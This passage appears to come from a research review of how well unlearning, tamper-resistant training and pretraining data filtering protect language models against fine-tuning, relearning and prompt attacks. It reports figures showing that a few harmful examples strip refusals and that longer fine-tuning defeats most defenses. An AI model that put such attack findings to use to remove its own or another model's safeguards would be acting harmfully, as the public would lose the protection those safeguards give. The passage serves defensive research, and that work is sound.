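| RMU with invariance, one dataset | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| RMU with invariance, three datasets | 0.33 | 0.36 | not reported |
| RMU, sharpness-aware | 0.34 | not reported | 0.40 |

The protection held up about as well after fine-tuning on unfamiliar tasks as after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems. For example, accuracy averaged 0.34 after fine-tuning on pairs of similar questions and 0.36 after fine-tuning on the mathematics. But relearning from the hazardous texts still weakened the protection considerably, and the sharpness-aware version resisted this better.

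A wider range of environments didn't help, which is the result most relevant to carry-over. The version in the third row used news articles and a commonsense reasoning test as well as the mathematics. On the three tasks that neither version had used in training, accuracy averaged 0.36 with one dataset and 0.35 with three. When Wang and colleagues added the same penalties to negative preference optimization, the averages were 0.44 with one dataset and 0.49 with three, so variety may even have hurt. They suggest that the training problem is harder when several datasets must be satisfied at once. Three datasets are a small sample, but few experiments vary the number of environments while keeping the method the same.

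To see why the penalty helps, Wang and colleagues compared the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the weights. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. With negative preference optimization, the cosine was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the weight change from unlearning. With the invariance penalty, it was 0.09, close to a right angle. An old behavior can survive new training if the two barely overlap, as the linear-layer mathematics suggested, and the penalty seems to have reduced the overlap.

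On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the invariance method did as well as TAR against the same six harmless tasks. Accuracy on the hazardous questions averaged 0.30 for both, compared with 0.39 for ordinary unlearning and 0.36 for latent adversarial training. Training took 7,442 minutes with TAR and 118 minutes with the invariance method.

The results of such tests vary a great deal with the details. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, relearning from 60 texts raised the accuracy of a model trained with sharpness-aware negative preference optimization by only 0.02, from a starting level of 0.44. In Fan and colleagues' own experiment, with the same base model and number of texts, accuracy rose by 0.29, from 0.26. Wang and colleagues' model started with higher accuracy, so it had much less knowledge to regain.

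### Longer attacks

Sixty texts are very few, and anyone who has a model's weights can train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses by the kind of later training each prepares for. Some protect the model against small shifts in its weights or internal signals, as sharpness-aware unlearning does. Others, including TAR, simulate a short attack. A third group scrambles the internal signals that harmful answers depend on. The remaining defenses make a model get worse at everything as it learns to do harm, for example by making the gradient for harmful answers point away from the gradient for ordinary tasks.

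They built six of these defenses into each of four models with seven or eight billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on 9,000 harmful answers for three passes, or 3,375 steps. The six included an adapted version of sharpness-aware unlearning but not TAR. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Every run left the model more harmful than it was before the attack, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

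The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against the defenses than the rise in every run, since the smallest rise was only 0.022. In Llama-3.1-8B, after three passes at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defenses made practically no difference.

One defense, which trains against harmful weight shifts and emphasizes the safety examples that the model handles worst, did keep harmfulness low in one model. In Zephyr-7B, harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, although the defended model started with a general-ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. In Qwen3-8B, harmfulness under the same defense rose to 0.363 before falling to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would have ended up with a harmful but much less useful model. Each run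 used a single random seed, so small differences between defenses may be due to chance.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar contrast between weak and strong attacks. Booster, another of the six defenses, penalizes the progress a model makes in one simulated harmful step. With tuned settings, it lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2 percent of the data. Under a full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR in that experiment kept harmfulness below 0.82. The defenses can therefore help against accidental loss of safety or half-hearted attempts to remove it, but still fail against a determined attacker.

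### Knowledge that was never there

The strongest resistance to fine-tuning so far comes from filtering the training data, rather than from exposing the model to weight changes during training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology before training, so the models never learned it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of training. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

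They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with the best earlier defenses. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid representation rerouting but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

Changing the prompt was another matter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right scientific abstract at hand. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Models with representation rerouting did not, even with the answer in front of them. So one defense was strong against fine-tuning and weak against a helpful prompt, and the other was the reverse. (Combining the two defenses helped against each attack alone, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with abstracts.)

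Neither result shows robustness to varied inputs carrying over to weight changes. Filtering makes the training data narrower, and the resistance comes from what the model lacks. Missing knowledge has to be restored fact by fact, because one fact about biology reveals little about the next. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data may be harder for an attacker than getting enough computing time. They note that the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests behind much of this research cost more than $200,000 to make. Mixing false biology documents into the training to replace the missing facts didn't help, and the models often scored higher on the hazardous questions.

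A trained disposition, such as honesty or refusal, is different because the model can still do the opposite. A model that refuses a request can usually answer it, and a model that tells the truth can also write a convincing falsehood. Fine-tuning only has to change which of these the model does, and a few examples are enough for that. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of Llama-2's refusals.

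TAR's results are consistent with this. TAR kept most of the hazardous biology knowledge from returning, but when Tamirisa and colleagues used it to protect refusal, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9 percent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. The refusal version was trained for 100 rounds and the biology version for 750, so the type of behavior may not fully explain the difference.

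Filtering training data doesn't seem to protect dispositions either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. A tendency to comply with harmful requests requires no precise facts, so a model can learn it from many kinds of text. Maini and colleagues had also found that, after safety training, models trained without the harmful text were sometimes easier to fool with hostile prompts. They reasoned that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it.
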